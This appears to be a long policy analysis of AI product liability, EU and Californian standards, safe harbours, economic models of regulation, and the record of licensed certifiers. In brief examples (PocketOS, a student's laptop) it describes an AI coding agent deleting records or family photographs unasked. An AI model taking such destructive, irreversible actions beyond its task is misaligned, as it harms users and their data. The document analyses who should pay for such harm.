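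Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They published the final text in July 2025. A few weeks later, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

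The safety and security chapter is for the developers of the most capable models. Much of it concerns how a company manages risk. Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains:

- overseeing risk
- owning it
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage it
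- providing assurance about how well they do so.

The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the developer must promote a "healthy risk culture". A court could use the developer's records to find out who should have acted on a warning, but the commitment does not limit how often a model may fail.

Signing gives a company a simpler way to show the AI Office that it complies with the AI Act, which non-signatories must demonstrate by other means. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. But the Parliament's researchers point out that only harmonised standards can provide a presumption of conformity. Signing also doesn't protect a company from paying damages, whereas Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have given developers a liability shield for committing to these European rules.

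### Paying for a defective product

The liability rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which lawyers call the Product Liability Directive. Each member state has to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

The new directive expressly defines software as a product, whereas American courts have not settled whether it is one. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

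A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after release, and the relevant safety requirements. A developer can therefore tell the court that it met a standard, but meeting a standard is not on the directive's closed list of defences.

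The EU's Court of Justice separated conformity with a standard from liability in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, but that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under national sales law. The case was about a contract, but the reasoning suits product liability just as well, so meeting a standard for market access doesn't settle who pays when the product causes damage.

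Member states can't pass a safe harbour, such as their own version of SB 3444, to block claims under the directive. They may not set a different level of protection unless the directive allows it, and neither national law nor a contract can limit a company's liability to the injured person.

PocketOS would get no compensation under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the deleted records were business data. But suppose a student asks a similar agent to tidy a laptop and it destroys ten years of family photographs. The directive covers data that people don't use for professional purposes, so the student could claim the cost of recovering the photographs. Some countries would also allow compensation for the distress.

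If the coding tool and the model inside it were both defective, the student could recover the full amount from either company. The two companies would then have to work out who pays what. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the student can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

A company can't reduce what it owes by showing that someone else contributed to the damage. If a hacker exploited a defect in the agent to delete the photographs, the manufacturer would still owe the student the full amount. This rule is nearly the opposite of Ball's proposed shield for user misuse, although the student would have to prove that the agent was defective, rather than a sound product that the hacker misused.

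### When breaking a safety rule proves a defect

A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it violated a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". This resembles negligence per se in American law, except that the violation is evidence of a defective product instead of a careless defendant.

Suppose emergency-call software classifies a heart attack as minor, the caller dies, and the family proves that the software did not meet the AI Act's accuracy requirement. The court would presume that the software was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the death if such a defect typically causes that kind of harm. The manufacturer could try to rebut both presumptions. Proving only that a page was missing from the technical file would probably not help the family, because the missing page is hard to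 connect with the death.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so ignoring one doesn't by itself violate a mandatory requirement. But if the software conforms to a listed standard on accuracy, the manufacturer will argue that the AI Act presumes the software meets the accuracy requirement, and that the family therefore hasn't shown a violation. That argument could prevent one presumption of defect, but it wouldn't end the case.

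The family would have other ways to win. After showing that its claim is plausible, it can ask the company for relevant evidence. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to hand it over, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. This last route may be the most useful against AI developers, since few families can explain why a neural network misjudged a phone call.

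Postponing the AI Act's requirements hurts claimants here. If the caller died before December 2027, the family couldn't rely on a violation of the accuracy requirement and would need another law or route.

### Two narrow defences

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Suppose a national law required emergency-call software to pass every uncertain case to a human operator, and a caller died while waiting in the resulting queue. The manufacturer could use this defence because the law left it no choice.

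Following a harmonised standard does not seem to count as compliance with a legal requirement, even though *James Elliott* made such standards part of EU law, because the developer could lawfully have chosen a safer design. If it did count, a committee could give its members a defence by writing a bad standard.

The other defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered. The manufacturer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. It isn't enough that the manufacturer didn't know about the defect or that its competitors didn't test for it.

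For software, the relevant period continues after release for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, because the product is still under its control. If the student lost the photographs after users had reported unwanted deletions, as in the PocketOS example, the developer could hardly argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Member states may also keep existing laws that deny companies this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

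Companies can normally argue that a defect arose only after they sold the product. The directive removes that argument if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. But a product isn't defective merely because the company later releases a better one, so adding a confirmation step in May would not by itself prove that the April version was defective.

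### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

A business like PocketOS has to rely on its contracts or on each country's ordinary law of fault. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, it would also have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that this fault caused the AI system's output.

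In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal matters most to businesses and to people whose damage the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system. They still have whatever rights national law gives them, but those rights differ between the 27 member states, and courts in some states may give more weight to a developer's compliance with a standard than courts in others.

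### Who sits on the committee?

Critics argue that companies have too much influence over the standards that apply to them. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the bodies writing AI standards as "heavily skewed towards the tech industry". Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reports the campaign group's main figure, that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represent corporate interests. A conference paper, *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, also puts the corporate share at over half and adds that other groups often cannot afford to take part.

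The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire that found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't check them. The Commission says it has no official statistics and can see only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

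The Commission also argues that industry should have a central role, because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It funds other groups so that they can take part. On average, the consumer organisation ANEC gets €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000 for their work on standards of all kinds. ANEC's experts helped with EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for that standard. These are improvements, but a large developer can still afford to send more people to more meetings.

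Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency from the standards bodies.

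### Paying to read the rules

People often have to buy the standards that form part of EU law. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page for EN 18286, offers the full text as a PDF "after purchase". The expense is small for a developer, but it is strange that an injured person must pay to learn what the law presumes to be safe.

In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards at issue, because they formed part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request once it has listed them. But it refuses to apply the ruling to drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, arguing that these have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

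So the emergency caller's family should be able to get a listed standard from the Commission without buying it. They will have a much harder time finding evidence that the committee considered a stricter limit and rejected it.

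## Would publicly approved standards work better than industry ones in liability cases?

Public approval would probably improve the standards that developers cite in court, because a company could no longer choose its own test. The effect on AI safety depends on whether developers have reasons to follow the standard and to go beyond it. A promise of immunity gives them a reason to follow it but removes much of their reason to do more.

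### The defendant did not write the test

Developers pay for the precautions a safety standard requires, while other people suffer many of the accidents. A committee of developers' engineers may therefore call a safeguard impractical when it is only expensive. A public body neither pays for the safeguard nor profits from leaving it out, so it is better placed to compare the cost with the harm. Learned Hand expressed the same worry in *The T.J. Hooper* when he remarked that a whole trade may lag in adopting new and available devices.

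But a public body can also write a poor test. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The Center, a digital rights group, warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

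Officials also need advice from people who understand the models, and many of those people work for developers or know them well. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this problem about expert witnesses, but it applies equally to a commission's advisers. They also think tort law may be harder for industry to influence than an agency would be, because many courts in different states decide the cases.

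Public approval is most useful when the public body has its own experts and is willing to reject a draft. The European dispute over who sits on JTC 21 shows that industry can still help write standards that need official approval.

### Do courts need a statute to trust a good standard?

A public process can give a court good reasons to trust a standard. Suppose a commission published a draft, answered objections and explained why it had set the limit at one unrequested deletion per 100,000 trial tasks. A judge could check that reasoning without repeating the commission's work. An industry committee could follow the same process, but it isn't required to.

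State designation can also earn auditors more trust than they deserve. BSA's letter opposing the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), points out that designation gives auditors credibility with courts even though the bill sets few minimum qualifications for them. Private bodies with public powers also face a legal problem. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cites a 2024 federal appeals ruling against FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, over the expulsion of a brokerage without enough government oversight. A court might likewise hesitate to defer to a certifier whose decisions no official had reviewed.

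The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original SB 813, arguing that courts don't need a statute to give weight to a good standard. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, they added that injured people shouldn't lose their claims because a standard is inadequate. Their argument implies that a special defence would be unnecessary if the standard is good and would harm injured people if it isn't.

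The argument leaves out a third possibility, in which the jury wrongly finds a developer negligent even though it followed a good standard. A compliance defence would prevent that mistake and could also spare the developer a long trial that it would eventually win. In a state like Pennsylvania, where the jury in a strict liability design case may never hear about the standard, the court can't count compliance in the developer's favour under present law.

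These gaps justify a weaker protection than immunity. A statute could guarantee that juries hear about a publicly approved standard, or require courts to presume that a developer who met it took care, while still letting the plaintiff show that the standard did not address the danger. The enacted text of SB 813, under which an audit is relevant but not conclusive, ended up close to the Consumer Attorneys' position.

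### Predictable costs for developers and insurers

Developers want to know in advance what the law requires. A verdict about one accident doesn't establish which precautions are enough for the next developer, and a jury in another state may disagree with it. In *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense*, Ausness counts specificity and uniformity among the advantages of rules made in advance. Reason Foundation praised the original SB 813 on similar grounds. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises an October 2024 RAND panel whose participants liked the flexibility of courts but worried that state decisions would vary widely.

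Uncertainty about liability can also keep good products off the market. A careful developer of a medical AI may decide not to release it for fear of a ruinous verdict, and patients who would have benefited go without it. A reliable standard could reduce that fear.

Insurers would also find a standard useful. Suppose an insurer knows that systems meeting a public standard have a 3% chance a year of causing a $100 million accident. It can expect to pay an average of $3 million a year, and it can charge more to a developer whose safeguards fall short of the standard. Members of the RAND panel, one of whom came from an insurance trade association, thought insurers could encourage good practice by requiring testing, documentation and monitoring.

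Insurers can regulate AI developers only while those developers are at risk of losing lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the reach of liability determines how far insurers can regulate a business. A developer with full immunity from certain claims doesn't need insurance against them, so no insurer has a reason to inspect the relevant safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives "blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard" as its example of a crude substitute for liability insurance.

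Immunity makes a developer's costs predictable by leaving the losses with victims, who usually can't predict them. A clear public standard gives some of the same certainty without shifting losses to victims, because developers at least know which precautions a court will ask about.

Publicly approved standards won't give companies as much as they want in liability cases. BSA feared that companies would get audits just to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it asked the legislature to say that lacking an audit can't by itself establish negligence. That seems a fair request in a voluntary scheme.

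### Hindsight

By the time of a trial, the jury knows which precaution would have prevented the accident. That knowledge can make a danger seem obvious even if it looked remote beforehand, a mistake psychologists call hindsight bias.

Suppose a safeguard costs $500,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $20 million accident. The expected saving is $200,000, so a reasonable developer could leave out the safeguard. If the accident then happens and jurors guess that the chance must have been 5%, the expected saving looks like $1 million and the developer looks negligent.

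A written standard helps because somebody decided before the accident which precautions were worth taking. But a private standard from the same year has the same advantage, so this is mostly a reason to have a standard and only a weak reason for a public body to write it. Public approval helps if the jury would otherwise suspect the industry of playing down the risk.

Judging behaviour after the event also has benefits. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows in a simple model that negligence law costs less to enforce than regulation because courts examine behaviour only when it has caused harm. The model suggests that courts should examine that behaviour in more detail than regulators do. A safe harbour protects developers from hindsight but gives up this closer examination.

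### Harms that lawsuits don't reach

Some harms rarely lead to a lawsuit that could deter anyone. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference and damage to the public's sources of information, which are hard to count as injuries or lost property. If a criminal steals someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that an AI system was involved. A catastrophe can cost far more than the developer owns, and judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate.

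A public standard can require precautions against harms that developers will never pay for, without waiting for someone to sue. An industry standard could too, but developers have little financial reason to include expensive precautions of this kind. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that tort law relies on each company's own estimate of its risks. The company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and a common minimum standard would restrain it.

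A safe harbour is an odd way to get developers to follow this kind of standard, though. A developer that doesn't expect lawsuits over election interference gains nothing from protection against them. The legislature would have to make the standard compulsory or offer protection against some other kind of claim, which would make it harder for people with those claims to recover damages.

### Shavell's case for using both

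The standard economic analysis of this problem, Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm they cause, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turns the first three into mathematics. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the company minimises

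*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

But a company that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is what the company owns. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, because the company can't pay more than it has. If some victims don't sue, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on care.

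Regulation has a different weakness. In the model, the regulator knows how dangerous companies are on average but not how dangerous each one is, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

In Shavell's numerical example, each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best rule makes every company spend $86.12 on care. If companies also face liability, each owns $80,000, and victims sue 90% of the time, the best rule falls to $70 and affects only companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The others spend more than $70 to avoid paying damages. If each company owns only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the threat of lawsuits is too weak to add anything to regulation, and the best rule goes back to $86.12.

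Shavell concludes that using both regulatory standards and liability is generally best. The standard can be fairly low because liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. Immunity for compliance would remove that incentive, so a regulator would need a stricter standard for everyone to get good results.

Shavell thinks the law roughly follows this pattern, since meeting a regulation doesn't normally make a company immune from liability. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also observe in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that judges tend to demand more than regulators where both regulation and liability apply. Liability may still need adjusting in some cases. Logue asks in *Coordinating Sanctions in Tort* what is left for tort law to do when another system already deals with the harm. For example, if developers already paid a tax equal to the harm they were expected to cause,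 full damages would charge them twice.

Shavell's model fits AI imperfectly. Its companies must meet the standard before they can operate, whereas Ball's proposal and California's SB 813 make participation voluntary for developers. The basic model also assumes that each company knows how much harm it could cause, which is doubtful for a new AI system. In an extension where the regulator knows something about the danger that companies don't, regulation becomes more valuable if companies have badly underestimated the risk.

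### What immunity does to the calculation

An invented example shows how the level of a standard and the reward for meeting it interact. Suppose an AI system could cause one accident costing $100 million, and its developer can choose among four levels of care. Unless it has immunity, the developer pays for any harm, even if it was careful. The developer will choose the level with the lowest figure in each of the table's last three columns.

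| Care level | Cost of care | Accident risk | Total cost (care plus expected harm) | Developer's cost if level 1 earns immunity | Developer's cost if victims recover half the time | Developer's cost if victims recover half the time and level 2 earns immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $5m | $5m |
| 1 | $1m | 6% | $7m | $1m | $4m | $4m |
| 2 | $3m | 3% | $6m | $3m | $4.5m | $3m |
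| 3 | $5m | 2% | $7m | $5m | $6m | $5m |

Level 2 is best for society because its total cost is lowest. A developer that always had to pay for the harm it caused would choose level 2 even without a standard, because it would bear the total cost itself. If the industry writes a standard at level 1 and the law grants immunity for meeting it, the developer spends only $1 million.

Lawsuits alone can also fail. If victims recover only half the time, because some never sue or can't prove their case, level 1 again becomes the developer's cheapest choice. In this case, a public standard at level 2 with immunity helps, because the developer would rather spend $3 million and owe nothing than face an expected cost of $4 million at level 1.

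Immunity can make people safer if lawsuits are weak and the standard is good. An industry standard at level 2 would have worked as well as a public one, but an industry that can get immunity by spending $1 million has little reason to require itself to spend $3 million. If a public body gave in to lobbying and chose level 1, the result would be the same as under the industry's standard.

Immunity also has to be valuable enough to make certification worthwhile. If victims recovered less than a third of the time, the developer wouldn't get certified. At a recovery rate of 10%, for instance, it could take no care and expect to pay only $1 million in damages. If victims recovered more than two-thirds of the time, it would choose level 2 even without immunity. A voluntary standard with immunity therefore helps only when the recovery rate is between one-third and two-thirds. It would probably do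 little to prevent catastrophes, because victims are likely to recover only a small part of their losses.

Ordinary negligence law already frees careful developers from liability. If a well-informed jury treated level 2 as reasonable care, a developer at level 2 would owe nothing, and it would choose that level even if careless developers paid damages only half the time. A public standard with immunity mainly adds advance notice of how much care is enough, which is valuable if developers can't predict what a jury will decide.

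### From floor to ceiling

Now suppose somebody discovers a fix that costs $500,000 and cuts the risk remaining at level 2 from 3% to 1%, preventing $2 million of expected harm. A developer with immunity has no financial reason to make the fix. A developer that pays for all the harm would save $2 million, and one whose victims recover half the time would save $1 million, so both would make it.

The most serious objection to a safe harbour, whether the standard is public or private, is that developers may do no more than the standard requires. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the vetoed SB 1047 would have set a floor, while the original SB 813 set a ceiling by "asking developers to do just enough to achieve and maintain certification". The committee also noted that SB 813 gave companies using certified products a perverse incentive not to look for dangers, because their immunity did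 not cover intentional misconduct.

The Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards* reports that courts have long refused to treat compliance with standards as a complete defense, apparently because producers who knew they were protected would stop improving. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that conditional liability shields could similarly freeze the AI industry's safety practices while the risks are still poorly understood.

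A defender of safe harbours could reply that customers and publicity also put pressure on developers. A company whose product causes a $100 million accident will probably lose business whether or not it pays damages. The prospect of losing business may be enough to make a developer fix problems that customers care about, but it is less likely to work when the victims are strangers who never buy anything from the developer.

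Another reply is that liability doesn't always increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. Making the supplier liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but also reduces the profits that pay for that investment, and the supplier may pass the cost on through higher fees. Liability increases safety on balance if companies can greatly reduce their safety-related costs. The $500,000 fix is cheap and effective, so liability should help here.

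Liability can also discourage companies from learning about their mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. A public standard could counter this by requiring developers to investigate accidents and keep records. Van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest letting these records count in the developer's favour, a much narrower reward than immunity.

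A legislature could also reduce certified developers' damages rather than eliminate them. Suppose victims recover half the time, and a developer certified at level 2 pays 40% less in damages. Level 2 would then cost it $3.9 million, compared with $4 million at level 1 without a certificate. The developer would still make the $500,000 fix, because doing so would save it $600,000 in expected damages.

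A legislature would have to guess the right discount. In this example, a 20% reduction is too small to persuade the developer to reach level 2, and a 60% reduction is so large that the developer no longer gains by making the fix.

### Standards age

Public approval doesn't keep a standard up to date. The federal rule FMVSS 207 sets how much force the back of a car seat must withstand. Most carmakers now test their seats to at least double the requirement, according to Berman & Simmons' *Proving Negligence In the Face of a Defendant's Compliance with Government Regulations*. The firm was writing for plaintiffs, so it had a reason to criticise the rule. But if its account is right, the industry has moved ahead of the public standard, which is the reverse of Hand's worry.

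An outdated standard does far more harm when compliance gives a company immunity than when compliance is only evidence. Under ordinary tort law, an injured passenger can tell the jury that competitors build much stronger seats, even if the seat met the federal rule. If compliance gave carmakers immunity, the passenger would lose however outdated the rule was.

Private experts may revise standards faster than an agency can, but they still need time to notice a new danger, agree on a response and publish it. Participants in the RAND panel feared that overly prescriptive rules would lock in outdated assumptions about what AI can do, and assumptions can become outdated quickly when models are updated weekly.

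Courts are also slow. Years may pass between a claim and a final judgment, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable claims settle without a ruling that could guide other companies. The delay matters less in an individual case, because a jury in 2029 can ask what a careful developer would have known in 2026, including anything it learned after the last revision of the standard.

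A legislature could limit the problem of outdated standards by providing that a standard loses any special legal effect after a year unless the public body approves it again. Developers could still use their compliance with an expired standard as evidence of care.

### Who bears the loss?

Immunity also leaves injured people without compensation. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the example of a companion chatbot that encourages its users to commit suicide. Under the original SB 813, a victim's family could not have sued over a certified product, although another California bill at the time, SB 243, would have given them a claim. The committee objected that immunities "force injured parties to absorb losses for which they are not responsible".

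Supporters can answer that preventing an accident is better than paying for it, and the invented example partly supports this. When victims recover half the time and the developer chooses level 1, the expected harm is $6 million, of which $3 million is uncompensated. A public standard at level 2 with immunity reduces the expected harm to $3 million, but none of it is compensated. Victims as a group are no worse off under the public standard, and fewer people are hurt.

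Immunity would leave the people who do get hurt unable to recover damages. Some victims could protect themselves. A business, for example, can keep separate backups and insure its data, which may cost less than suing. A pedestrian has no similar way to prepare for an accident with a self-driving car, so immunity for harms to bystanders should come with a compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries.

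### The standard-setter and the reward

The example can separate the effect of a stricter public standard from that of immunity. The table assumes throughout that victims recover damages half the time when the developer has no immunity.

| Arrangement | Care the developer chooses | Total cost | Average loss that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Level 1 | $7m | $3m |
| Industry standard at level 1, with immunity | Level 1 | $7m | $6m |
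| Voluntary public standard at level 2, without immunity | Level 1 | $7m | $3m |
| Voluntary public standard at level 2, with immunity | Level 2 | $6m | $3m |
| Compulsory public standard at level 2, without immunity | Level 2 | $6m | $1.5m |

Who sets a standard affects how much care it requires, whether it covers harms that nobody will sue over, and how far a court should trust it. A good public body can offer advantages on all three without a safe harbour. A clear written standard gives advance notice and some protection from hindsight, whoever writes it.

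Immunity from liability persuades developers to join a voluntary scheme, and it gives them far more certainty than a rule that treats compliance only as evidence of care. But it also removes the liability incentive to exceed the standard, leaves victims uncompensated, and makes an outdated standard much more harmful. Having a public body write the standard instead of a private one doesn't solve any of these problems, though a stricter standard would leave fewer victims.

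The compulsory standard without immunity does best in the table. A developer subject to it would also make the $500,000 fix, which would lower the total cost to $4.5 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues reach a similar view without calculations. They would probably prefer regulation to tort law if they had to choose, but they want developers to face both.

A compulsory standard can still be too strict, and a legislature may not have the votes to pass one. Immunity is easiest to defend when the votes are lacking, provided that lawsuits are too weak to make developers take good care but strong enough that developers want protection from them. It also depends on certifiers staying strict when developers can switch to more lenient ones.

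## Can licensed certifiers be trusted to stay strict?

A certifier that developers choose and pay can lose business by being strict. Suppose two licensed certifiers offer the same legal protection, but one requires safeguards that cost $3 million and the other requires safeguards that cost $1 million. A developer saves $2 million by choosing the lenient certifier, so the strict one has to relax its requirements or lose clients. Critics of licensing schemes call this a race to the bottom.

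Certifiers face more pressure to be lenient when their certificates carry more weight in court. If a certificate is only evidence of care, a plaintiff can tell the jury that the certifier passes everyone, so a lenient certificate protects the defendant less than a strict one. If any valid certificate defeats the claim, both protect the defendant equally until the government revokes the lenient certifier's licence.

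Studies of other industries mostly support the worry, and one of them also tested a remedy.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and sends a report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to find out how accurate the reports were and what would improve them.

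Gujarat's auditing rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and its reports for other factories could become void.

That last rule closely resembles Ball's main safeguard, under which every client of a disgraced certifier loses its legal protection. It doesn't seem to have worked in Gujarat. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

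The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
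- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

In 29% of audits under the old system, auditors falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

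In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those 15 reported more truthfully at the reformed factories. Reasonably qualified auditors gave inaccurate reports when their clients could replace them and nobody repeated their measurements, so the problem wasn't simply that Gujarat had licensed dishonest auditors.

The regulator could punish auditors but barely used the audits because it assumed they were unreliable. Licensing AI certifiers could fail similarly. If a commission never re-tests certified models, it won't know which certifiers have been too lenient and should lose their licences.

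The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They think the parts depend on one another. If only the fees rose, auditors could take both the higher fee and a bribe. With re-checks alone, an auditor that wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The reform also didn't make factories noticeably more likely to submit an audit, and better auditors can't help with the roughly 30% of factories that submitted none in a typical year.

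### Competing to say yes

When clients choose who checks them, competition between checkers may lead to more leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed vehicles at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New facilities seem to have used leniency to break into the market.

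The study is observational, so garages in crowded areas may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. But the explanation is plausible. The state restricted the price of a test, and most drivers just want to pass, so leniency was one of the few things a garage could offer.

This complicates Hadfield and Clark's proposal that private regulators compete on price and efficiency while the government holds safety constant. Like drivers, developers with a release date to meet want to pass. If the government can't measure how strict a certifier is, competition will probably reward leniency as well as efficiency.

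Credit ratings may be a closer comparison than garages, since a few agencies serve large companies repeatedly. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew rapidly around 2000. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that in industries where Fitch had gained more market share, the two older agencies' ratings were higher, matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

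Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may simply have grown in industries whose companies deserved better ratings.

Two studies of credit ratings, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, are further evidence that the source of the money matters. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team judged these more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

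Limiting the number of AI certifiers would only partly help. Developers would have fewer chances to shop for a lenient certifier, but each certifier would depend more on each client. A certifier with three equally large clients loses a third of its income if one leaves.

### When the checker doesn't see the product

Certifiers can also fail without any race to the bottom, because they don't look closely enough or because they depend on the manufacturer for information.

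The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world and filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that assessed the implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, and PIP went out of business. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too.

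Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court left each country to decide when a careless notified body owes patients compensation.

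National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017. In 2021, in a case brought by other women with PIP implants, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The threat of liability may therefore do little to keep certifiers strict, and the same may be true in the United States, where suits against them also face obstacles. The EU's newer medical device rules do more to prevent a repeat because they require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

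TÜV Rheinland had mainly checked PIP's design file and quality system, so its certificates showed little about what was in the implants. An AI certifier that reads a developer's policies and interviews its staff, but never runs the model, could make the same mistake. This is a serious problem for California's SB 813, whose final definition of an audit covers a company's internal controls.

The FAA lets selected Boeing employees, rather than an outside certifier, do much of the certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Two 737 MAX aircraft, a model certified this way, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of incorrect data from a single sensor.

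In its final report in 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives found several cases in which Boeing employees representing the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA officials responsible for pilot training also didn't know how powerful Boeing had made MCAS. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each employee who represents it and by prohibiting Boeing from interfering with their work.

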